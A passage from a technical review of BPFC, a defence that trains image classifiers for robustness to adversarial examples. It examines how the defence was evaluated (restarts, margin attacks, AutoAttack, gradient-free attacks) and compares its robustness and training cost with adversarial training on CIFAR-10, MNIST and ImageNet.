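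BPFC's accuracy levels off as the attack takes more steps. Addepalli and colleagues measured 41.7% with 7 steps, 35.7% with 20, 34.68% with 50 and 34.44% with 1,000. Going from 50 steps to 1,000 reduced the number of correctly classified images by only 24 out of 10,000.

However, Addepalli and colleagues used steps of 2 levels throughout and report no runs with other step sizes. If the most harmful value for a pixel lies somewhere inside the budget, steps of that size can jump back and forth across it, and adding more steps doesn't bring the attack closer. Larger steps could also help by carrying the attack over small bumps in the loss, and they helped break clean logit pairing.

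*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) proposes a related check: comparing a one-step attack with stronger ones. A large gap in accuracy means that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss further away. BPFC's accuracy is 15.7 points lower under PGD-1000 than under FGSM, about twice the 7.6-point gap for the adversarially trained network, so its loss is probably more curved around an image than that network's. Networks with severe gradient masking have far larger gaps than BPFC. One that Gomes trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 16 levels had 77.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

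### Many random starting points

PGD may find an adversarial example from one random start but not from another. If one start in 100 succeeds, 1,000 restarts will almost certainly find an adversarial example. If only one in 10,000 succeeds, 1,000 restarts will find none about nine times in ten.

Addepalli and colleagues ran 50-step PGD on 1,000 test images with up to 1,000 restarts. BPFC's accuracy was 35.6% after one run, 35.1% after 100 and 34.9% after 1,000, so the 999 extra runs fooled it on only seven more images. They fooled the adversarially trained network on four more. This is the best evidence that BPFC's robustness on CIFAR-10 isn't just due to unlucky starting points for the attack.

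The MNIST result is less reassuring. With 100-step PGD, 1,000 restarts cut BPFC's accuracy from 84.0% to 79.9% and the adversarially trained network's from 92.9% to 90.6%. BPFC's published MNIST accuracy of 85.7% comes from a single run of PGD-1000, so it is probably a few points too high.

Restarts change only where the attack begins. All 1,000 runs used the same loss and step size, so a weakness in either would affect them all.

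### A variant that looked better and was not

A variant trained by Addepalli and colleagues shows why a single run isn't enough. It replaces the squared distance between the two lists of logits with the sum of absolute differences (the ℓ1 norm). The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Penalty | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 | PGD-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance (BPFC) | 82.4 | 50.1 | 41.7 | 35.7 | 34.4 |
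| Sum of absolute differences | 92.1 | 68.3 | 57.1 | 46.8 | 35.9 |

The variant scores higher in every column, including PGD-1000, and its clean accuracy is almost that of the ordinarily trained network (92.3%). A developer who ran only PGD-1000 would have picked the variant.

However, the variant loses 10.9 points between PGD-20 and PGD-1000, while BPFC loses 1.3, a warning that the variant's robustness may not be real. Addepalli and colleagues then ran PGD with 500 steps and 100 restarts on 1,000 test images, and the variant's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 24.8%, a loss of 127 images. They concluded that the variant had been masking its gradients. BPFC lost seven images in a test that also allowed 50,000 gradient steps per image, so the two losses are comparable. The 24.8% is still an upper bound, since more restarts or a different attack might have lowered the accuracy further.

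The difference may arise because the squared penalty weighs rare, large disagreements more heavily than the absolute penalty does. Increasing the gap between two logits from 1 to 10 multiplies the squared penalty by 100, but the absolute penalty by only 10. The absolute penalty therefore discourages less strongly a network that is flat nearly everywhere and very steep in a few places, a shape that is hard for gradient attacks to search. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

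### The margin between classes

Cross-entropy is not exactly what an attacker wants to raise. An attack succeeds when a wrong class overtakes the correct class y, which happens when the margin

m(x′) = max over j ≠ y of g_j(x′) − g_y(x′)

rises above zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy is instead a weighted sum over all the wrong classes,

Σ p_j · ∇(g_j − g_y), over all j ≠ y

where p_j is the probability that the network gives to class j.

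The difference could matter for BPFC because its consistency loss rewards small logits, which make the probabilities more equal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network gives a picture of a frog 28% for "frog", 24% for "truck" and 6% for each of the other eight classes. "Truck" is the obvious target, but it gets only a third of the weight in the cross-entropy gradient. Multiplying all the logits by five would give "truck" 99% of the weight without changing any predicted label. An attacker can do this before computing the cross-entropy, or can attack the margin directly. The size of BPFC's logits is unpublished, so it isn't clear how much either change would help the attacker.

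Addepalli and colleagues aimed PGD-1000 at particular wrong classes, but they chose the least likely class or a random one, and likely rivals make better targets. Accuracy was 65.2% with the least likely class and 63.1% with a random one, far above the 34.4% under the ordinary attack. They also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a margin, but its result is an average distance, which doesn't show how many images the model still classifies correctly when each pixel may change by up to 8 levels.

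Later in 2020, members of the same laboratory published a stronger margin attack called GAMA. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, measure the margin between probabilities and add the term

w · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂²

which is the squared distance between the network's probabilities for the attacked image and for the original. The weight w shrinks to zero during the attack. At first the extra term smooths the loss and steers the attack towards classes whose probabilities are already moving, and by the end only the margin counts. The attack starts from a corner of the permitted region, with every pixel moved up or down by the full budget. A version that aimed at the five most likely wrong classes in turn was the strongest attack on all ten adversarially trained networks in their comparison.

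GAMA would be a natural attack for testing BPFC. Its extra loss term has almost the same form as BPFC's consistency loss, with the attacked image in place of the coarse copy, so it searches directly for the large changes in output that BPFC training is meant to prevent.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack does part of the same check, because one of its two versions of PGD uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Accuracy is normally somewhat lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and the gap can be large even when PGD runs for many steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a network with 51.31% accuracy under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

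AutoAttack is still needed when two other attacks give similar results. Gomes tested a published defence called Adversarial Interpolation, which kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD and 73.0% under the gradient-free attack SPSA, but only 39.0% under AutoAttack.

Addepalli and colleagues give no result for BPFC on AutoAttack, the most widely used standard test. That is understandable, since AutoAttack came out in March 2020, only months before the conference where they presented the method.

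### Attacks without gradients

An attack that doesn't use the network's gradients is unaffected by flaws in them. It should normally be weaker than PGD because it has less information, so if it does better, something is wrong with the gradients.

Addepalli and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates the gradient by shifting the image slightly in random directions and recording how the loss changes. Under this attack, BPFC was 70.5% accurate and the adversarially trained network was 70.8% accurate. SPSA was weaker than PGD, which they took as confirmation that BPFC does not mask its gradients.

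That conclusion doesn't follow, because SPSA was too weak an attack to reveal much about either network. The two differ by 12.6 points under PGD-1000 but by only 0.3 under SPSA. PGD computes the sign of every slope exactly, whereas SPSA estimates the slopes from random directions. SPSA ran for 5 steps with a batch size of 128, which presumably means 128 directions per step. With n directions and d pixel values, the estimated slope for a typical value has a signal-to-noise ratio of about √(n/d), which here is √(128/3,072), or 0.2. If all the slopes are of similar size, the estimate gets the sign right for about 58% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. Pooling all five steps would raise that to about 68%.

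Gomes used 256 directions and 15 steps, six times as many directions in total, but even that was not always enough. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a network trained with clipped gradients to 0.0%, although the network kept 41.0% under SPSA and 11.5% under PGD. Accuracy was lower under PGD than under SPSA, as expected when gradients are not masked. The figures are multiples of half a point, so the test set was probably small, but not small enough to explain the 41-point difference between SPSA and AutoAttack.

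A better test would run SPSA with thousands of directions per step, or use Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack. The useful count is the number of images that survive PGD with restarts but fail under the gradient-free attack. Addepalli and colleagues made this kind of comparison with random noise. Every image that had survived PGD with 100 restarts also survived 100,000 random changes, but noise is such a weak attack that any misclassification would have been alarming.

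BPFC also resisted adversarial examples made for other networks, scoring 80.15% on 7-step PGD examples made for a ResNet-18 and 80.42% on those made for a VGG-19, another common network. Both scores are close to its clean accuracy. Masking can produce the opposite result, in which examples made for other networks do more damage than those made with the network's own gradients. But the ordinarily trained network scored 0% on the ResNet-18 examples, which suggests that they were made for that same network. Such examples may depend on weaknesses that BPFC training removes. Examples made for a second BPFC network, trained from different starting weights, would be a harder test.

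### Attacks on the consistency loss

For their adaptive attack, Addepalli and colleagues used PGD to maximise

a · CE(x′, y) + b · ‖g(x′) − g(q(x′))‖₂² − c · ‖x′ − q(x′)‖₂²

where CE is the cross-entropy and a, b and c are weights. The second term looks for images on which the network disagrees with its own coarse view. The lowest accuracy for any setting was 34.41% after 50 steps, compared with 34.68% for ordinary PGD. They describe b = 1 as the training loss with the same settings, but that matches only the first 25 epochs. By the end of training the weight was 729, and the largest value of b they tried on CIFAR-10 was 10.

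One of the results can't be right as published. The table shows accuracy in per cent after 50 steps, with c = 0.

| Weight of the consistency term (b) | With cross-entropy (a = 1) | Without cross-entropy (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34.61 | 34.58 |
| 0.5 | – | 34.41 |
| 1 | 34.52 | 59.16 |
| 10 | 35.30 | 35.30 |

In the last column the consistency term is the whole loss, so b only multiplies it by a constant. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, which doesn't change when the gradient is multiplied by a positive number. All four settings are therefore the same attack, and their results should differ only because of the random starting points. These have very little effect in the same test on Fashion-MNIST, where the four results lie between 80.18% and 80.22%, and on MNIST, where they lie between 91.34% and 91.38%. On CIFAR-10, however, one result is about 25 points above the others, and even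 the other three are spread over 0.9 points.

Most likely, the cross-entropy was still included in three of the four runs. For b = 0.1 and b = 10, the results with and without it are almost identical at 7, 20 and 50 steps. The odd value of 59.16% would then be the only real result for the consistency term alone. It would also fit the other two datasets, where attacking that term alone was much weaker than ordinary PGD (80.2% against 67.7% on Fashion-MNIST). A typing error is less likely, because the values at 7 and 20 steps are equally odd. Rerunning the four settings on the released network would confirm or rule out this explanation.

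If this explanation is right, the 34.41% came from a run that included the cross-entropy. That would undermine the claim by Addepalli and colleagues that the consistency term alone gives an attack as strong as PGD on CIFAR-10, but it would not make BPFC less robust than reported.

The consistency term could also plausibly be a poor target, because the network can disagree with its coarse view by becoming more confident in the correct class, which does not help an attacker. In addition, rounding has a slope of zero, so an ordinary gradient passes only through g(x′) and ignores g(q(x′)) unless the attacker substitutes a slope for the rounding step, as BPDA does. Addepalli and colleagues do not say whether they made this substitution. A bad substitute can be worse than none. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, examined SABRE, a defence whose supposedly smooth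 rounding function sloped the wrong way almost everywhere, so gradient steps led away from the adversarial examples.

Addepalli and colleagues included the third term to find images whose low-order bits have small values, where they thought the defence might be weakest. But their quantiser shifts every value to the middle of its bin, so the term as written pulls pixels towards the bin centres. A pixel at 112 equals its own coarse value, so the term is zero there, even though the pixel's five lowest bits add up to 16. A pixel at 96, with all five of those bits at zero, is as far from its coarse value as the quantiser allows without noise. Pulling pixels towards the bin centres may still be worth trying, because the consistency loss is zero there whatever the network has learned, but it did not help the attack. With a = 1 and b = 0, accuracy rose to 34.89% for c = 1 and 39.60% for c = 10.

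BPFC's defence lies entirely in the trained weights, so an adaptive attack should target the effects training might have had on them. This would take only small changes to ordinary PGD. The attack could enlarge the logits before computing the cross-entropy, in case training has shrunk them, and average the gradient over several nearby images, in case the loss is bumpy. It could also start from the corners of the permitted region, as GAMA does.

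### An attack that must succeed

At a budget of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image a single label, which is correct for at most 10% of the pictures if ten classes are equally common. A higher score means that the attack failed to find a change that exists, so it isn't evidence of robustness. Carlini cites a score of about 92.66% at this budget as one sign that the evaluation of SABRE was wrong. After he corrected one line of its code, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 fell to 0%.

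Addepalli and colleagues raised the budget for 7-step PGD to about 25 levels on CIFAR-10 and half the range on MNIST, and reported zero accuracy at large budgets. BPFC passes this check, but that is weak evidence of robustness, because the check can expose a broken attack but can't show that an attack is strong enough at a small budget. In tests by Gomes, the Feature Scatter defence also fell to 0.0% accuracy under PGD with no limit on the budget, yet at 8/255 it kept 67.5% under PGD and only 39.0% under AutoAttack.

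The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool both have no limit on the size of the change they make to an image, but Carlini-Wagner made BPFC misclassify 100% of the test images and DeepFool only 89.51%. This gap probably doesn't mean that BPFC fails the test. DeepFool looks for a small change that alters whatever label the network gives. If the network mislabelled the original image, the new label may happen to be correct, and the attack then counts as having failed. BPFC mislabels 17.6% of clean images, more than enough to account for the gap of 10.5 percentage points. The ordinarily trained network shows the same pattern, with 7.7% of clean images mislabelled and DeepFool falling 5.3 points short of 100%.

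### No independent test so far

There appears to be no independent re-test of BPFC, and no AutoAttack result for it from anyone. val-iisc notes on its code page that adaptive attacks broke earlier methods that trained without adversarial examples, which is a good reason for someone outside the laboratory to try to break BPFC.

Sriramanan and colleagues ran GAMA and AutoAttack on four of the networks that the BPFC paper had used for comparison. They cite BPFC, but their tables do not include it. This does not necessarily mean that BPFC did badly, since the tables cover only adversarial training and an undefended network.

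Their results allow a guess at BPFC's accuracy under AutoAttack. One of their networks, a ResNet-18 trained on FGSM examples from random starting points, has almost the same accuracy as BPFC under weaker attacks, with 49.9% under FGSM and 35.0% under PGD-20, compared with 50.1% and 35.7% for BPFC. AutoAttack reduces that network's accuracy to 33.2%, so if BPFC behaves in the same way, its accuracy would be about 33%. But the two networks were trained with very different losses, and the variant with absolute differences also seemed robust until the attacks used restarts. The figure of 34.4% is therefore best treated as an upper bound, and nobody outside the laboratory has checked it.

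## Comparing the result with adversarial training

Even BPFC's published robust accuracy is lower than that of adversarial training on every dataset where Addepalli and colleagues compared the two. The table gives their 2020 accuracy results in per cent. The attack is PGD-1000 on the three small datasets and PGD-100 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Budget | BPFC, clean | BPFC, attacked | PGD training, clean | PGD training, attacked |
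|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 82.4 | 34.4 | 82.7 | 47.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 87.2 | 67.7 | 87.5 | 79.1 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.1 | 85.7 | 99.3 | 94.1 |
| ImageNet | not stated | 40.82 | 12.82 | 47.91 | 19.06 |

On the small datasets, λ was chosen to match the clean accuracies, so the methods differ only in accuracy under attack. There, BPFC scores lower than PGD training by 12.6 points on CIFAR-10, 11.4 on Fashion-MNIST and 8.4 on MNIST. The gap on MNIST looks small because few attacks succeed on that dataset. BPFC mislabels 14.3% of the attacked digits and the PGD-trained network 5.9%, so BPFC makes 2.4 times as many errors, compared with 1.2 times on CIFAR-10. In the smaller test with 1,000 restarts, the gap was 10.7 points on MNIST and 11.3 on Fashion-MNIST.

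BPFC did far better than the other methods compared that train without adversarial examples. On the three small datasets, ordinary training gave at most 0.3% accuracy under PGD-1000, and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, gave 0.0%.

However, the comparison left out a stronger competitor. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 from 2019, trained with a penalty on the curvature of the loss, at 83.11% clean accuracy and 38.50% under AutoAttack. Both figures are higher than BPFC's, even though BPFC was tested with PGD-1000, which is an easier test than AutoAttack. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, count curvature penalties among the methods that replace the search for adversarial examples with a penalty on the shape of the loss. These penalties save less computation than BPFC because they need gradients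 with respect to the image, which BPFC's loss does not.

### The ImageNet result

Both ImageNet networks are ResNet-50s. Addepalli and colleagues trained the BPFC network with settings close to their CIFAR-10 settings and took the adversarially trained one from a public software library. They don't state the attack budget, but it was probably 8/255, because Sriramanan and colleagues at the same laboratory used that budget for an ImageNet ResNet-50 from the same library.

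Addepalli and colleagues describe the ImageNet trend as similar to that on CIFAR-10 and conclude that the method scales to large datasets. The robust accuracies partly support this, since BPFC's is 67% of the adversarially trained network's on ImageNet and 73% on CIFAR-10. But the two networks have the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas BPFC's is 7.1 points lower on ImageNet. Changing λ would probably not improve both clean and robust accuracy, because raising it increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Tuning the other settings for ImageNet might help.

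The paper's main text reports only an attack that aims for a random wrong class. Under this attack, BPFC scores 32.91% and the adversarially trained network scores 43.43%. As on CIFAR-10, this attack is much weaker than one that aims for any wrong class. The 12.82% figure is in the supplement.

### DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

BPFC does better against DeepFool and, on one dataset, against the Carlini-Wagner attack. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the changes these attacks needed to alter a label, so higher is better.

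| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary training | PGD training | BPFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 0.176 | 1.098 | 2.755 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.108 | 0.697 | 0.804 |
| Fashion-MNIST | DeepFool | 0.467 | 3.429 | 3.620 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.406 | 2.142 | 1.789 |
| MNIST | DeepFool | 1.601 | 5.316 | 6.289 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 1.427 | 3.053 | 3.041 |

An attack may miss the shortest change that fools a network, but it can't find a shorter one, so the lower of the two averages is the better estimate. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's changes are 1.6 times as long as Carlini-Wagner's for the PGD-trained network and 3.4 times as long for BPFC. BPFC's lead over the PGD-trained network is a factor of 2.5 under DeepFool but only 15% under Carlini-Wagner, so most of the lead under DeepFool comes from DeepFool failing to find shorter changes. DeepFool treats the network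 as linear around the current image and steps towards the nearest boundary, so it does badly where the network is strongly curved. BPFC's large drop in accuracy between FGSM and PGD also suggests such curvature.

The remaining 15% is weak evidence of robust accuracy at a budget of 8 levels per value. A few very resistant images can raise an average length, and a Euclidean attack can put most of its change into a few pixels. In tests by Sriramanan and colleagues, a large network trained with a method called TRADES had an average Carlini-Wagner length of 0.705 and 53.18% accuracy under AutoAttack. A ResNet-18 trained with a method that needs less computation had a longer average, 0.745, but lower accuracy, 43.72%. Showing an advantage against Euclidean attacks would require the share of images still classified correctly at a fixed Euclidean budget, which Addepalli and colleagues don't report.

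The two methods also have similar accuracy when the attacker cannot use the defended network's weights. On CIFAR-10, BPFC scored 78.9% against FGSM examples made for a VGG-19, and the PGD-trained network scored 80.2%. Against examples made for another small network, the scores were 81.4% and 85.0% on Fashion-MNIST, and 94.2% and 95.8% on MNIST.

### What a training run costs

The main computation in training is the forward and backward passes through the network. BPFC needs two pairs of these passes per image and update, one for the original and one for the coarse copy. Ordinary training needs one pair, and PGD training needs eight.

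Addepalli and colleagues also timed regularised single-step adversarial training. This method makes one FGSM example from the image and another from a randomly shifted copy, then penalises the squared distance between their logits. It takes roughly four pairs of forward and backward passes, two to make the examples and two to train on them.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Pairs of passes | Seconds per epoch | Total for 100 epochs |
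|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 39.6 | 1 h 6 min |
| BPFC | 2 | 69.4 | 1 h 56 min |
| Regularised single-step | about 4 | 127.2 | 3 h 32 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 257.8 | 7 h 10 min |

The measured times, all from one Titan-X graphics card, fit the pass count well. The seven extra pairs of passes in PGD training add 218.2 seconds, or 31.2 seconds per pair. At that rate, BPFC should take 70.8 seconds and regularised single-step training 133.1 seconds, both within 5% of the measured times. A developer can therefore estimate the training time of other methods by counting their passes.

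Over 100 epochs, BPFC takes 5 hours and 14 minutes less than PGD training, a saving of 73%. The saving is greater on the greyscale datasets, where PGD training conventionally uses 40 attack steps. An epoch on these datasets takes about 199 seconds with PGD, compared with 11.8 seconds with BPFC on Fashion-MNIST and 14.0 seconds on MNIST.

On current hardware, BPFC would save little time over PGD training on datasets the size of CIFAR-10. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that a full CIFAR-10 training run with a close relative of ResNet-18 took 3.25 minutes with ordinary training and 18.73 minutes with PGD training. If BPFC takes 1.75 times as long as ordinary training, as it did in 2020, it would take about 5.7 minutes in that setup, 13 minutes less than PGD training. The relative saving still matters for large datasets and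 for developers who train many networks.

### Adversarial training with a single step

PGD training is a computationally heavy method to compare BPFC with, and forms of adversarial training that use a single attack step need less computation. In the fast single-step method of 2020, the developer starts from a random point within the budget, takes one FGSM step, clips the result back to the budget and trains on it. This takes one forward and backward pass for the attack and another for the update, the same number as BPFC.

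Later in 2020, Sriramanan and colleagues compared several such methods with PGD training on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 for each. When rounded, their figures for the PGD-trained network match those in the BPFC paper, so the two papers almost certainly used the same network and their results are comparable. The pass counts in the table are estimates based on how each method works.

| Training method | Pairs of passes | Clean | PGD-500 | AutoAttack |
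|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 2 | 89.24 | 34.17 | 33.16 |
| Fast single-step | 2 | 82.83 | 46.03 | 43.12 |
| Guided single-step | about 3 | 80.49 | 53.08 | 47.30 |
| Regularised single-step | about 4 | 82.29 | 45.79 | 43.72 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 82.67 | 46.96 | 44.57 |
| TRADES | about 12 | 81.73 | 52.16 | 48.75 |

Random-start FGSM is the older method from *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. The fast method refines it with a different step size, early stopping and a learning rate that rises and falls during training. Sriramanan and colleagues' guided training takes the squared distance between probabilities from their GAMA attack and uses it both to make the attack and to update the weights. TRADES penalises a similar difference but uses a multi-step attack.

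AutoAttack scores are between 1.0 and 5.8 points lower than PGD scores in every row, so BPFC's 34.4% under PGD-1000 cannot be fairly compared with the last column. A drop in the same range would put BPFC's accuracy under AutoAttack between 28.6% and 33.4%. Guided training and TRADES, which both penalise differences between outputs for a clean and an altered image, have the two largest drops. The logit penalty that Liu and colleagues tested also raised accuracy under PGD but not under AutoAttack. BPFC uses a penalty of this kind, so the earlier guess of about 33% may be too high. Regularised single-step training is a counterexample, because it also penalises logit differences but drops by only 2.1 points.

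Compared under PGD alone, BPFC performs poorly for the computation it takes. Fast single-step training uses the same number of passes and has about the same clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is 46.03%, 11.6 points higher than BPFC's. Random-start FGSM has almost the same robust accuracy as BPFC and 6.8 points more clean accuracy. Raising λ doesn't close the gap, since even BPFC's more robust setting has lower clean and robust accuracy than the fast method. RobustBench lists a similar network trained with the fast method at 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% under AutoAttack, so the method's result doesn't depend on one laboratory.

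BPFC has a small hardware advantage because its two forward passes don't depend on each other, so a graphics card with spare capacity can run them together. In adversarial training, the attack has to finish before training on its result can begin. However, single-step adversarial training needs memory for only one batch at a time.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step methods risk catastrophic overfitting, which BPFC avoids. *SORA* (2026) defines catastrophic overfitting as a sudden fall in robustness to multi-step attacks, down to 0% within a few epochs, while robustness to FGSM rises rapidly, and reports that it occurs mostly in single-step training. Clean accuracy stays high, as *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out, so a developer who watches only clean accuracy and training loss can miss the fall in robustness.

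In an extreme case from the BPFC paper, plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 produced a network with 92.9% accuracy on clean images and 96.9% under FGSM, but 0.4% under 7-step PGD and 0.0% under 20-step PGD.

One cause is gradient masking, since the network can learn to make the single step produce images that are easy to classify. That alone doesn't explain why the network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. FGSM computes its step from the correct label, so the pattern it adds to an image can carry information about that label. The network can then learn to recognise the pattern instead of the picture. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a similar explanation, which it calls trigger overfitting. It groups catastrophic overfitting with backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a pattern in the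 training images that later makes the network give a chosen label.

Remedies include random starts, attack steps whose size adapts to each image, and starting the attack from perturbations saved in earlier epochs. N-FGSM draws its starting noise from a range wider than the budget. These remedies reduce the risk, but some fail when the budget grows. The table gives accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack, from *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). "Free" training uses the same backward pass to update both the attacked image and the weights.

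| Dataset | Training | 8 levels | 12 levels | 16 levels | 32 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Free | 40.23 | 28.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 46.95 | 33.30 | 22.29 | 11.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | N-FGSM | 22.68 | 14.57 | 10.30 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 23.78 | 15.61 | 10.93 | 4.13 |

N-FGSM stays within about a point of PGD training at budgets up to 16 levels, but fails completely at 32. At the usual budget of 8 levels, both low-compute methods still work.

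Larger networks can also cause problems. When Sriramanan and colleagues switched from a ResNet-18 to a much larger network, the accuracy of fast single-step training under AutoAttack stayed at 43.1%, which they attribute to catastrophic overfitting. Guided training improved from 47.30% to 50.27% with the same change.

A developer can detect a collapse by running PGD on some validation images after every epoch and keeping the best network so far. Ten PGD steps on 1,000 images take about 10,000 pairs of forward and backward passes, while a single-step training epoch on 50,000 images takes 100,000, so the check adds about 10% to the compute. BPFC already uses a similar check to choose the final network. Collapses can still waste whole runs. If half of all runs fail, a developer needs two on average for each success, which doubles the compute the method requires.

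BPFC never trains on FGSM examples, so the model can't learn to recognise their pattern. It can still learn to mask its gradients, as the variant with absolute differences did, so it still needs to be tested for masking.

### Adversarial training since 2020

Adversarial training has improved a great deal since the BPFC paper. The 2024 network with 73.71% robust accuracy still leads the CIFAR-10 table in an April 2026 copy of RobustBench, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first. The network is a WideResNet-94-16, which has 94 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the basic design. It has about 366 million weights, calculated from its layers, compared with about 11 million for a ResNet-18. Its training data included 6,000 synthetic images for every real one.

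Much of that lead comes from larger networks and more training data, so smaller networks make a fairer comparison with BPFC. The table lists CIFAR-10 entries from RobustBench, with BPFC's published figures in the first row.

| Network | Synthetic images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPFC, ResNet-18 (2020) | none | 82.4 | at most 34.4 |
| ResNet-18 (2022) | none | 85.71 | 52.48 |
| PreActResNet-18 (2021) | 100 million | 87.35 | 58.50 |
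| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |

With the same architecture and no extra images, adversarial training is now at least 18 points ahead of BPFC in robust accuracy and more than 3 points ahead in clean accuracy. Sravanti Addepalli is the first author of both the BPFC paper and the paper on the 2022 method in the second row. BPFC might also benefit from synthetic images, especially since its consistency loss needs no labels, but there appears to be no published test of this. If BPFC's robust accuracy under AutoAttack were 33%, it would rank 92nd of the 99 entries in the April table.

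Fast adversarial training has made similar progress. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a fast method that otherwise collapses in half of its runs. With the safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a ResNet-18 averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Under a second strong attack it scored 50.44%, compared with 50.51% for a multi-step PGD method. Four runs are too few to rule out occasional collapses, because even if each run had a 20% chance of failing, all four would succeed about 41% of the time. Even so, fast methods have gained about 7 points under AutoAttack since 2020 and have nearly caught up with PGD training on small networks.

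Attacking fewer images shortens multi-step training. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* uses a selection ratio of 20%, which cut training time from 36.63 to 15.95 minutes on CIFAR-100 and from 230.21 to 114.03 minutes on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of larger photographs. Ordinary training took 8.07 and 64.68 minutes respectively, so selective training took 1.8 to 2.0 times as long, close to BPFC's ratio of 1.75. The paper also reports higher robust accuracy than full PGD training on both datasets and on CIFAR-10. If others confirm these results, BPFC no longer has a clear speed advantage even over multi-step training.

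The savings from selection vary, however. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) also attacks only part of each minibatch and claims to nearly halve the training time on CIFAR-10, but its measured times are 255.62 minutes for full PGD training and 198.53 minutes for the selective version, a saving of 22%.

In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut total training time by about 17% by using ordinary training on unmodified images for the first 20 of 100 epochs. The 2020 timings for ordinary and PGD training imply the same saving. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 70.16% to 72.97%, and accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, at 36.21% compared with 36.23%. However, their adversarially trained baseline is weak, more than 8 points below the PGD-trained ResNet-18 of Sriramanan and colleagues, so the method may help less in a better-tuned setup.

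Johnson and Rim's method, the recent one most similar in approach to BPFC, also trains without searching for adversarial examples. It uses the fact that many networks are linear within small regions of the input space. From an ordinary forward pass, it identifies which units are active and which directions the network amplifies most. It then penalises changes to the predicted label along the matching directions in the output. An epoch takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, 8.7 times less than training with 40 steps.

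Johnson and Rim tested this method only on MNIST and measured budgets as a fraction of the image's Euclidean length. Their networks match 40-step training up to a budget of 0.012 and 3-step training up to 0.02, but fall behind at larger budgets. These budgets are very small. At 0.075, AutoAttack reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 99.48% to 88.40%, so at 0.02 even an undefended network would misclassify few digits. Like BPFC, the method is therefore not a replacement for adversarial training on photographs.

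### Choosing between the methods

A builder who needs the highest robust accuracy should use multi-step adversarial training, with as large a network and as many synthetic images as the budget allows. Multi-step training is also the better choice when the attacker can make changes well above 8 levels, because single-step methods are more likely to collapse at that size. It is also safer when a failed run would be expensive, for example on a large dataset with budget for only one run.

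When training time is limited and the perturbation budget is around 8/255, a recent single-step method with a PGD check after every epoch is a better choice than BPFC, because it takes about as long to train and gives more robustness. A developer who already has working PGD code could instead attack only selected images, after confirming on a small run that this reduces training time.

BPFC is most useful for research into how much robustness a network can gain without seeing adversarial examples. It may also suit a developer who wants some resistance to small changes but can't easily add an attack to the training code, since BPFC requires only a rounding function and a second forward pass. The curvature penalty is also worth testing if the developer can compute gradients with respect to the image.

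BPFC compares best with single-step adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST. Its accuracy there under PGD-1000 is 67.7%, 4.1 points lower than that of regularised single-step training, but it trains in half the time, which saves ten minutes over 50 epochs on the 2020 hardware.

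## Other ways to train with coarse images

BPFC is one of several ways to make a network rely on the coarse content of an image. Liu and Zhou gave bit planes to separate classifiers, Qian and colleagues added a loss on the high bits to adversarial training, and Lu and colleagues trained first on degraded images and added detail later. None of these three methods uses BPFC's consistency loss.

### Classifiers that take bit planes as input

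Liu and Zhou (2020), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Learning with Robust Auxiliary Classifiers*, combine an ordinary network with extra classifiers that take bit planes as input. Splitting each 8-bit colour value into its bits turns the three colour channels into 24 binary channels. They found that successful attacks mainly change the low-order bits, so an attack that alters every colour value still leaves many bit channels unchanged. The idea does not require adversarial examples during training.

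However, an attack's strength depends on which planes flip and how heavily the classifier relies on them, so the number of changed channels is a poor measure of it. If brightness values are evenly spread, raising a pixel by 8 levels flips about 1.9 of the eight planes on average (plane 3 always, plane 4 half the time, plane 5 a quarter of the time, and so on), while raising it by one level flips about 2.0. When a high plane flips, that input jumps across its whole range, from 0 to 1 or back.

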